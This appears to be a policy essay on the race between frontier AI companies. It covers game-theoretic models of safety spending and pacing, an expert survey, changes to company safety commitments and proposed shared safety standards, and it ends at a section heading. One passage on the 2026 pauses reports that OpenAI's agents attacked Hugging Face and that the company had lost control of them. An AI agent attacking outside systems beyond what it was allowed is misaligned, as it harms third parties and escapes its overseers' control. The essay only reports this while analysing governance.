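*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

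A high *µ* means that teams differ a lot in capability, so skimping on safety makes little difference to who wins. The model also includes enmity, *e*. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/*µ*. Winning is worth *s·e* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains *s·e·*ε/*µ*. But it has also made its own AI more dangerous, which matters only if it wins, so it loses ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at

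*s = µ/(e·n)*

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

For example, suppose *µ* is 2 and enmity, *e*, is 1. With two teams, both choose complete safety, and the chance of disaster is zero. With three teams, each chooses a safety level of 2/3, and the chance of disaster is 33%. With five teams, it is 60%. Adding teams raises the risk because each team is less likely to win and so has less reason to worry about the danger of its own AI, while the benefit of reducing safety stays the same. Lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster with five teams from 60% to 20%.

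More surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. Take two teams, again with *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1. The chance of disaster is zero if they know nothing about capabilities, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if each also knows its rival's. A team that knows it is weak knows it must take risks to have a chance of winning. When both teams know both capabilities, the danger comes from close races. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without tempting the second team to overtake it, so it sets its safety level to its lead divided by *e*. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

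These results have exceptions. When capability and enmity are both low, it can be safer for the teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. Extra teams can also reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that skimped on safety.

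The leading AI companies resemble the model's close race in some respects. They publish their AI systems' test scores and can use each other's products, and Amodei estimates that the US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the model leaves out customers, courts and regulators, and its race ends when somebody builds the first AI. It also assumes that precautions slow a team down, so it can't be evidence that they do. The model is mainly useful for showing which changes make a race more or less dangerous, and its percentages are not forecasts.

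The result about knowledge mostly doesn't conflict with the openness that Askell and her colleagues recommend. They mainly want companies to be open about their safety work, whereas the dangerous knowledge in the model is about capability. A company could publish its safety budget without revealing how good its next AI system will be. The two are harder to separate when a company publishes tests for dangerous abilities, since these show both how careful it is and what its system can do. Armstrong and colleagues also recognise that secrecy makes trust, and therefore agreements, harder to achieve.

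They suggest merging teams to reduce the number of competitors. For companies, this would conflict with antitrust law and with open entry. Their other suggestions, such as building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims, would reduce enmity while leaving the competitors separate.

### How experts rate the danger

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states race to develop and use AI and so become more likely to release unsafe systems.

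Experts rated the severity only of risks they knew about. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each was over the next five years. Harm counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Assuming that organisations and governments carried on as before, the experts gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They put the chance of competitive dynamics causing a catastrophe at 16.6%. Assuming instead that organisations and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, they put it at 7%, one of the largest drops in the study.

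These numbers are alarming, but they come from specialists in AI risk, some of whom volunteered for the study. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy do. When all the experts named the three risks that concerned them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common answers.

The fall from 16.6% to 7% suggests the experts think something can be done about racing. But the question didn't specify the pragmatic efforts, so some experts may have had ordinary regulation in mind rather than cooperation between companies. The study is reasonable evidence that informed people take the problem seriously, but it can't show how much safety work companies have given up.

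### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's behaviour is more direct evidence. Its 2023 framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set out levels of capability and the safeguards that each level required. Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. PC Gamer quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. On 24 February 2026 the company released a new version without that promise.

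Anthropic's reasons closely match Askell's argument. GovAI reports that the main one was a collective action problem, because the danger depends on what every frontier developer does and Anthropic would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told *TIME* it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. In its new policy, quoted in Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*, Anthropic warns that one developer pausing while less careful ones carried on "could result in a world that is less safe".

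In terms of the game, Anthropic thought that *b* was very low. A company that pauses alone gives up its position, and the public may be no safer. This is good evidence that competition can make a company withdraw a safety commitment. Anthropic had an interest in giving this explanation, since "our rivals forced us" sounds better than "it was too expensive". But the explanation is plausible, and a company known for its caution had something to lose by making the change.

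But a company can withdraw a promise without doing less safety work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) provides for published risk reports, a safety roadmap and external review. thezvi notes that Anthropic had strengthened some safeguards, but complains that it has basically given up on hard commitments and now relies on arguments that it finds reasonable itself.

It also isn't entirely clear how firm the old promise was. Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disagreed about whether earlier commitments of this kind had always allowed exceptions. One found it odd to read a promise to delay as if it ended with "unless other groups are not also delaying".

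In April 2025 OpenAI updated its *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for managing severe risks, to allow such an exception. Under the update, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew criticism.

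The provision makes it written policy that OpenAI may answer a rival's safety cuts with its own, although the conditions make it harder to use as an excuse. The most useful condition is that OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival, because this stops it from matching the rival's cuts in full. The requirement about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Once a rival has released a dangerous system that criminals can use, OpenAI could argue that a second one adds little risk. If every developer had the same provision, the least careful company would pull the others down to slightly above its own level. The provision allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has done so.

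In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried about a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. In Armstrong's model, a company that kept such a promise would have very low enmity towards that rival.

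The promise was still in the Charter on OpenAI's website in late June 2026, but it no longer seems to have much influence. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, lists five principles and does not repeat the promise, which Euronews (2026) took to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. In June, OpenAI (2026) said that those five principles guide its work. Altman does expect periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, which is closer to a joint pause than to helping a rival win.

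The original promise was also easy to avoid, because OpenAI could decide for itself whether a rival shared its values and was close enough to AGI. And when several companies are only months apart, it isn't obvious which one OpenAI should assist.

### The pauses of 2026

Some frontier developers have slowed down out of caution without waiting for a common rule. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September, and Anthropic delayed its next model in November.

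The pauses are weaker evidence that companies will pause when it would seriously hurt their business. OpenAI paused after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Whatever its rivals do, a company that has lost control of its agents has good reasons to stop, such as avoiding lawsuits and further embarrassment. Anthropic's delay was short and came two months after the heads of the biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, so both companies may have expected more restraint than usual from their rivals.

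OpenAI complained of a competitive disadvantage, and *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026) reports that it also ruled out a stock market listing in 2026 because of safety concerns, which might give Anthropic more room for its own listing. This is roughly what we would expect if being careful alone puts a company at a disadvantage, though companies postpone listings for many reasons. However, Anthropic's share price rose on the day it announced its delay. If investors consistently reward caution, *b* is higher than Anthropic feared in February, and companies need less trust in each other to be careful.

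Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, then slowed down anyway nine months later. It seems a company may be willing to pause when circumstances are right, but not to commit to pausing before it knows what its rivals will do. A voluntary delay like this does less for cooperation than a promise would, because rivals can't count on it happening again.

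## How much cooperation is enough

When Anthropic delayed its next model, its rivals remained free to keep developing theirs. Companies could go further and slow down together. Each would keep to the slower pace out of self-interest, because it expects that if it sped up, the others would too. Or they could follow a common rule that somebody enforces with inspections and penalties.

Different kinds of restraint need very different amounts of cooperation. A company can restrain itself without talking to anyone. For restraint to be self-enforcing, companies need a shared idea of the right pace and some way to see whether the others are keeping to it. An enforced rule also needs someone with power over every competitor, usually a government. If the arrangements without an enforcer work, baseline cooperation need not include one.

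Several researchers have used mathematical models of the AI race to study how much cooperation is enough. Their models can show what kind of cooperation would be enough for a given amount of danger, but not how dangerous AI is.

### Pacing without an enforcer

In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, if he would support a pause provided that all his competitors were certain to join it. He replied, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". The economists Fudenberg and Koh start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026). A few weeks later, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), they asked when companies that care only about profit would slow down to a safe pace without a government forcing them to.

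In their September model, two companies each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A company's capability is its total progress so far. The safety threshold is the amount of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle, and it rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. If *g* is 0.5, the threshold rises half as fast as a racing company's capability.

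A disaster can happen only when the more capable company is above the threshold. The hazard, *λ*, is the rate at which disasters then happen. A disaster ends both companies' profits forever, whichever of them caused it. A company's profits grow at a rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate *β* with its rival's, so if both advance at full speed, both companies' profits grow at *α − β*.

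Suppose the hazard is the same however far the leader goes above the threshold. Starting from the threshold, the companies can race forever, or they can pace, which means that both advance at exactly the threshold's speed. Racing makes profits grow faster but exposes them to the hazard. If *r* is the rate at which companies discount future profits, the total value of each company, as a multiple of its current yearly profit, is

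*1 / (r + λ − (α − β))* if both race, and *1 / (r − g(α − β))* if both pace.

Pacing is at least as good as racing when

*λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)*

The right side is the profit growth the companies give up by pacing. If *g* is 0.5 and *α − β* is 0.1, the cutoff is 0.05, or about a 5% chance of disaster per year. With a discount rate of 15%, for instance, pacing is worth 10 times current profits. Racing is worth about 14 times current profits if the hazard is 2%, 10 times if it is 5%, and less than 8 times if it is 8%.

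This comparison shows which outcome the two companies would prefer if they could choose together. It doesn't show what each will do when it has to choose for itself. For that, Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, patterns of behaviour in which neither company can gain by changing course alone. They find three regions:

- If the hazard is below *(1 − g)(α − β)*, racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing is not.
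- If it is between *(1 − g)(α − β)* and *(1 − g)α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above *(1 − g)α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The lower cutoff is the same as in the joint comparison, but the upper cutoff is new. It is 15% a year if *α* is 0.3 and *β* is 0.2. At hazards between 5% and 15%, both companies would be better off if they both paced, yet they can get stuck racing.

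The cutoffs differ because rivals reduce each other's profits. Suppose one company is slightly ahead and has just reached the threshold, while its rival will race no matter what. If the leader slows to the threshold's speed, it gives up 15 percentage points of profit growth a year and avoids the hazard until its rival catches up. If both companies slow down, each gives up the same 15 points but gets 10 back because its rival is slower too, for a net loss of 5 points. In the hockey example, the cutoff for slowing alone corresponds to how dangerous the game has to be before a player would wear a helmet alone.

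In the middle region, companies can keep pacing without contracts or fines by threatening to race. Each stays at the threshold as long as the other does, and if either departs from it, both race forever. The threat is credible because the best response to a racing rival is to race.

But the companies still need to cooperate a little to reach the pacing equilibrium rather than the racing one. A company that expects its rival to race will race too. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down against such a rival loses only about 1.5% of its value, but that is enough to make it race. Public statements can therefore help even if nobody can enforce them. When the heads of the biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace in September, they at least gave each other some reason to expect a slowdown.

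Pacing is easier if safety research goes faster. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the two cutoffs from 5% and 15% to 2% and 6%. Pacing is harder if companies start too late. If capability is already far above the threshold, the leader would lose so much by waiting for safety to catch up that it prefers to keep racing and accept the danger.

The most serious limit on this result is that the companies lose only their own profits in a disaster. With these numbers, they would rather race than pace at a hazard of 4% a year. People outside the companies would presumably find this appalling, but neither company would want an agreement. The cutoffs also rise with the profits at stake, so if capability increased profits twice as fast, the companies would accept twice the hazard.

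### Secrecy and trust

The threat to race works only if a company notices that its rival has sped up. AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so outsiders may underestimate how far a company has got. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a lag between when a company develops a capability and when it deploys it and its rival sees it. A company can race secretly during the lag and build a lead that it can keep even after its rival responds.

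In the middle region, pacing holds only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above and a hazard of 8% a year, the formula allows a lag of up to about three years. The limit falls to about one year at 6% and six months at 5.5%. Above the upper cutoff, pacing holds regardless of the lag, because companies are cautious for their own sake. Below the lower cutoff, transparency doesn't help.

The two economists suggest that an embedded evaluator, an independent assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside a company, could shorten or remove the lag. Besides finding dangerous behaviour, evaluators could also assure each company that its rivals aren't secretly racing ahead, although they would have to share some of what they saw at one company with the others.

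*Racing to Ruin* examines trust more closely. In its model, a company that stops can never start again, and the danger comes only from pushing the frontier forward. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational, they stop by a definite point. A company that stops there knows that its rival will see this and, with nobody left to race against, will also prefer to stop. But if companies learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster occurs.

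Fudenberg and Koh then let each company suspect that the other is a "crazy type" that will never stop. They consider a case where two rational companies would both like to stop immediately. If trust in the rival's rationality is low, the companies always race to disaster. If trust is moderate, they may stop at once or race forever. If trust is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever.

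At moderate levels of trust, slightly faster monitoring can break an arrangement in which both companies would have stopped immediately. If a company can quickly learn that its rival has stopped, it may wait for the rival to go first. Much faster monitoring restores the arrangement, so small improvements in verification may be less useful than they seem.

### Racing for a prize

The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a less hopeful conclusion about voluntary restraint. He models three companies during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides once what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. It uses 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

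The companies go faster than they would if they chose their speed together, for two reasons. First, they are competing for a commercial prize, and a company that is a year ahead of a rival has 2.5 times the rival's chance of winning it. Second, a catastrophe at any company wipes out all three, but each company takes into account only its own third of the losses that its speed causes.

Gan measures these forces by how much a month's delay would have to reduce the hazard before a company would accept the delay. For a racing company, the required reduction is

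*Nr + κ(N − 1)π*

where *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three companies, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, this comes to 0.75% + 7.5%, or roughly 8.3%. Companies that decide together need only *r*, or 0.25%, because somebody gets the prize at any speed and they count the whole hazard. So racing companies turn down many delays that all of them would welcome under a common rule.

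In the main scenario, racing companies spend half of their computing power on capability research and get through the takeoff period in 18 months. Under the common rule that is best for the three companies together, it takes 69 months. The chance of catastrophe depends on the arrangement:

| Arrangement in Gan's main scenario | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All three race | 75.0% |
| All race, but each must spend 25% of its computing power on safety | 53.6% |
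| One company alone slows to the pace of the common rule | 57% |
| Common rule that adds at most 12 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on the delay | 5.8% |
| Common rule, plus a 25% safety share | 4.1% |

A minimum level of safety spending reduces the danger less than one might expect, because the companies use the extra safety to go faster. They raise the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 75%, the most the rule allows. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House accord, which covers safety controls but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

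The common rule, though, nearly halts capability research by cutting it to 0.06% of computing power. The companies still finish in under six years only because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A milder rule that delays them by a year leaves the chance of catastrophe at 47%, so a small agreement on pace isn't enough in this scenario.

The race could also slow without an agreement if a head start mattered less to who wins. If it mattered half as much, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 49%. A head start might matter less if customers could easily switch to a better model that came out later.

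### How much to trust the numbers

Gan stresses that his inputs describe an illustrative scenario and are not estimates. He took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a research group, and then set the strength of the contest so that racing companies in his model would match those figures. The model's own findings concern how the same companies would behave under other arrangements.

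Gan also considers a less alarming starting point, a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A common rule lowers that chance to 3.8%, which removes about 85% of the danger, compared with 92% in the main scenario. But the absolute reduction is much smaller, 21 percentage points instead of 69, so people who think the danger is moderate have less reason to accept years of delay.

The reason for the race also changes. In the main scenario, the contest for the prize explains about 65% of the gap between racing and a common rule, averaged over two ways of calculating it. At a risk of 25%, it explains 44%, and the shared hazard matters more. Below a risk of about 12%, the model no longer fits the assumed behaviour, because impatience and the shared hazard alone would make companies go faster than assumed. This limit is uncomfortable because Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers give median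 estimates of 5% to 10%. He can reply that those estimates don't assume a takeoff at full speed, which should be more dangerous than the average future.

Gan's common rule is also best only for the companies. He leaves out what customers lose when better AI arrives years later, and what everyone else loses in a catastrophe. The first loss is a reason to go faster than his rule and the second is a reason to go slower, so the right pace for society could be either.

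### One company's restraint

If one company slows to 0.06% on its own, the other two also slow down, but only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the common rule would achieve at that pace. Milder restraint achieves a similar share. If one company alone cuts its research to 10%, it achieves 30% of what a common rule at 10% would.

Gan correctly concludes that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. But in this scenario, restraint by one company in three still gets nearly a third of the benefit. That would lower the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points, which would be an enormous achievement.

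By Gan's formulas, this would cut the company's chance of winning the prize from one in three to little more than 1%. A company might do it out of conscience, but its investors would be unlikely to let it continue for long.

These results partly contradict Anthropic's warning in February that the world could be less safe if one developer paused alone. But Gan assumes that all the companies are equally careful, whereas Anthropic was worried about leaving the lead to less careful ones. He also finds that rivals can react to a small slowdown by speeding up, if the prize is small compared with what the companies would keep anyway. His main scenario is exactly on the border between rivals speeding up and slowing down, so he can't say in general whether they would follow a company that slows down.

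The political economists Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are more optimistic in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of them work, if one company credibly commits to being slower and safer, its competitors should slow down too, and this can leave all of them better off. A one-off delay like Anthropic's is not such a commitment.

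### Publishing everything

Gan finds one arrangement that works as well as a common rule without imposing a speed limit, in which every company immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable. No company can then get ahead, so the contest for the prize disappears. Each company's research also advances the frontier they all share, which brings forward everyone's arrival and raises everyone's risk in the same proportion. No company therefore has a reason to discount the risk, and they all slow to the same pace as under the common rule.

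Armstrong found that a race can become more dangerous when teams know one another's capabilities. This seems to conflict with Gan's result, but Armstrong's teams learn only how far ahead or behind they are, while Gan's companies also get the leader's methods, so nobody is behind. Publishing test scores may therefore make a race worse even though publishing the research behind them would make it better.

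In practice, publication would fall well short of this ideal. Companies could publish late or keep their best ideas private, and either would partly restore the contest. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals. Gan treats the danger mainly as AI pursuing goals its developers didn't intend, so his model doesn't cover criminals who use the published methods. His result is more useful as evidence about why companies race than as a practical plan for stopping them.

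### When caution is a waste

Safety rules can also be too strict. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model a large population of AI developers who race in pairs. Safe developers pay for precautions and advance at speed 1. Unsafe developers skip them and advance at a higher speed *s*, but each faces a probability *p* of a disaster that destroys all its gains. Developers copy whoever is doing well, rather than calculating the best strategy as they do in the economists' models.

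Consider a short race in which the final prize matters far more than any income along the way. If everyone is unsafe, the winners get the prize *s* times as fast, but only a fraction 1 − *p* of them survive to enjoy it. The developers are better off if everyone is safe when

*p > 1 − 1/s*

But an unsafe developer always beats a safe one to the prize, so the danger has to be greater before safe behaviour spreads by itself:

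*p > 1 − 1/(3s)*

If unsafe developers are 50% faster, *s* is 1.5 and the two limits are about 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers learn to be safe and need no regulation. Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off being safe, but they copy one another and become unsafe, so regulation helps. Below 33%, Han and colleagues find that developers as a group do better by being fast, and a safety rule would make them lose useful innovation.

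In longer races, where regular income matters more than a distant prize, safe behaviour mostly spreads without help. When the risk is low, developers can even be too careful, and Han and colleagues suggest encouraging them to take more risks. A regulator who mistakes a long race for a short one could therefore do harm.

This is a useful warning against assuming that more safety is always better, but the 33% limit shouldn't reassure anyone. The paper measures social welfare by the developers' average gains. In its main version, a disaster harms only the unsafe developer, and even when the researchers spread the harm, it falls only on those in the race. If a disaster also hurt millions of people who were not competing, regulation would become worthwhile at a much lower level of risk. Still, some precautions cost more than they are worth, and a common rule requiring them would make every company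 waste money equally.

### More competitors

Cooperation might be less necessary if there were fewer companies. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider a fixed pool of resources divided among a growing number of firms. As the number grows, the firms together spend more on speed and less on safety, so AGI, if built, is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

They also find that once the number of firms passes a critical level, firms keep racing even though each expects to lose from building AGI. Dziuda explains in the UChicago Harris article that this can be rational because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This might explain how a company's leaders can sincerely warn about AI while building it as fast as they can. It could also explain why they ask for regulation, since a rule for everyone would let them stop racing, which they would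 prefer.

The critical number also matters for limits on computing power and other resources. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a market with few firms, however, it can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. Limiting computing power in such a market could therefore make AGI less safe. The researchers also see promise in a public AI project that puts safety first, which could make private firms more cautious.

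In the other models, adding competitors usually makes the race more dangerous. In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four. Han and colleagues find that with more developers in each race, regulation is necessary over a wider range of risks, because an unsafe developer is more likely to win. The exception is in Armstrong's model, where extra teams can make a race safer when capability matters a great deal.

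Even so, merging companies is a poor substitute for cooperation. With two companies, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's scenario is 53%, almost ten times the chance with three companies under a common rule.

### Which kind of cooperation is the minimum?

None of these models supports relying on one company's restraint. They differ on whether its rivals would slow down, speed up or carry on as before. Even in those where rivals slow down too, the company that goes first takes a risk that a common rule would remove.

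The models of Fudenberg and Koh and of Han and colleagues also have a level of danger below which companies prefer to race. That level is 5% a year in the worked example of Fudenberg and Koh's model and 33% for a whole race in Han and colleagues' example, a difference so large that the models don't support a specific number. But the pattern appears whether companies plan ahead or merely copy one another, which makes it more believable.

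The models differ most on whether companies can keep a voluntary agreement. Fudenberg and Koh think companies can if the danger is high enough and they can see what their rivals are doing. Gan thinks a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold, because each company would gain by speeding up again. They reach different conclusions mainly because the companies in Gan's model choose their pace once and for all, so none can punish a rival that cheats. Han and colleagues do include developers who start out safe and then copy what their opponent did in the previous round. But in short races with a huge prize, including them doesn't widen the range of risks at which safe behaviour wins, because an opponent who has been unsafe from the start is already ahead.

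How much cooperation is enough depends on whether companies can respond to cheating before it is too late. If AI progress is fairly steady and companies expect to compete for many years, an agreed pace and good monitoring might be enough. If a few months' lead could decide the whole race, a company that discovers a rival's cheating can't do much about it. The minimum is then an enforced rule with penalties large enough to outweigh the benefit of winning. If *Pacing the Frontier* is right about how fast progress could become, voluntary pacing may work now but fail once progress speeds up, when it is most needed.

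In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a companion paper about agreements between countries, Gan (2026) finds that cooperation can last only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either side gains from the agreement. Cooperation also gets harder to sustain over time, because as computing power grows during a pause, a secret project can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves the other side less time to react. In one example, the agreement can hold for just under 19 months.

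If the danger is too small to worry the companies but large enough to worry everyone else, neither monitoring nor trust between the companies will help, because they would happily agree to race. The public would then need a government to impose a rule that the companies don't want.

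## Shared safety standards that have been proposed

A government that wanted to impose such a rule had many proposals to borrow from by December 2026, including promises companies had made and laws already in force. These proposals cover what developers disclose, how they test their models, which test results should make them stop, who checks their work, what they report when something goes wrong, and how fast they may develop AI.

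The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is only a page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes much of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

- Controls that monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep them from hacking into other systems
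- An internal team that checks whether those controls work
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks them
- An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed

The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. Until they do, the Accord does not specify how good the controls have to be. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not create a common auditor or specify a single way of testing. The Accord also has no penalties and no limit on speed, so Gan expects it not to slow the race. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. The board committee may prove to be the most useful part, because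 it gives particular directors the job of acting on a warning.

Amodei had asked for more in his September essay. He proposed that every frontier company bring in embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that their governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. By December, Anthropic had brought in evaluators and OpenAI had partly done so. The meetings under the Accord could produce common standards, but nobody has agreed on limits on the pace. On global cooperation, Amodei credits the White House with steps towards an incident hotline with China. His November essay outlines five principles for US legislation that would turn much of the plan into law.

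### What developers disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to follow its own framework.

The law therefore requires companies to keep their promises but mostly lets them decide what to promise. The public can then hold a company to its framework, but the company has a reason to keep the framework vague, since it would have fewer commitments to violate. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach. It also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later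 ones.

The European Union's AI Act requires more. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce any serious risks to society, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these requirements. Developers that follow the code send their detailed safety reports to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, 1,500 times the maximum for a single violation in California.

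Most of these duties don't apply to small developers. The two state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and their main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and so falls under the stricter duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

These thresholds are easy to apply, but they measure a model's size better than its danger. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, in the training data. DeepSeek's V3 model, from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American ones, yet V3 competed with the best models of its day. Distillation makes the problem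 worse because it lets a developer get more ability from less training. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission also designate a smaller model as risky based on what it can do.

Amodei wants disclosure to start earlier. Under his outline, a company would assess a frontier model's risks when it begins training the model and when it starts using it internally (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). This would close a gap, because a model can do harm before any customer has used it.

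### Common tests and thresholds

AI companies have made more progress on shared tests, which let people compare models, than on shared thresholds, which define unacceptable results. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum publishes guidance on testing models and writing safety frameworks, and its members have agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. But a company can ignore the guidance without penalty, and the Forum does not inspect its members.

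Governments could set the tests instead. OpenAI called in September for technical standards under US leadership. In June, Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary government review of certain frontier models before release. According to the trade site PPC Land, this restored part of what he had abolished on his first day in office in 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. Their support is encouraging, but welcoming a voluntary review commits a company to little, because the company can decline the next one.

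Amodei's version would be compulsory. Government agencies, or private organisations with a government licence, would test frontier models for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to the public, the government could block its release or stop the company from training it or using it internally. Stanton quotes Amodei's condition that officials follow a well-defined process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

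The companies still disagree about thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to say which risks they would consider intolerable, but each then defined its own. Pachocki's call in November was an attempt to fix this. Amodei suggests letting the authorities halt training or deployment when a model reaches a given capability level without matching safeguards, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

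Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, worked out what a shared threshold could mean for rivals. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
4. Researchers study the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
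5. Developers resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

Under one proposed scheme, if a company found a danger, other developers would pause too. The company would no longer have to stop alone, a problem that worried Anthropic in February, when it gave up its promise to pause. In the weakest version of the scheme, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. They could also sign an agreement, hire a single auditor to test everyone's models, or pause because the law requires it.

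However, the scheme gives a company that is about to overtake its rivals good reason not to look too hard for bad results, since one company's bad result stops everyone. A trailing company might welcome a pause that gives it time to catch up on other work. A single auditor would reduce both problems, because no developer would be in charge of the test that determines whether everyone stops.

### Evaluators inside the companies

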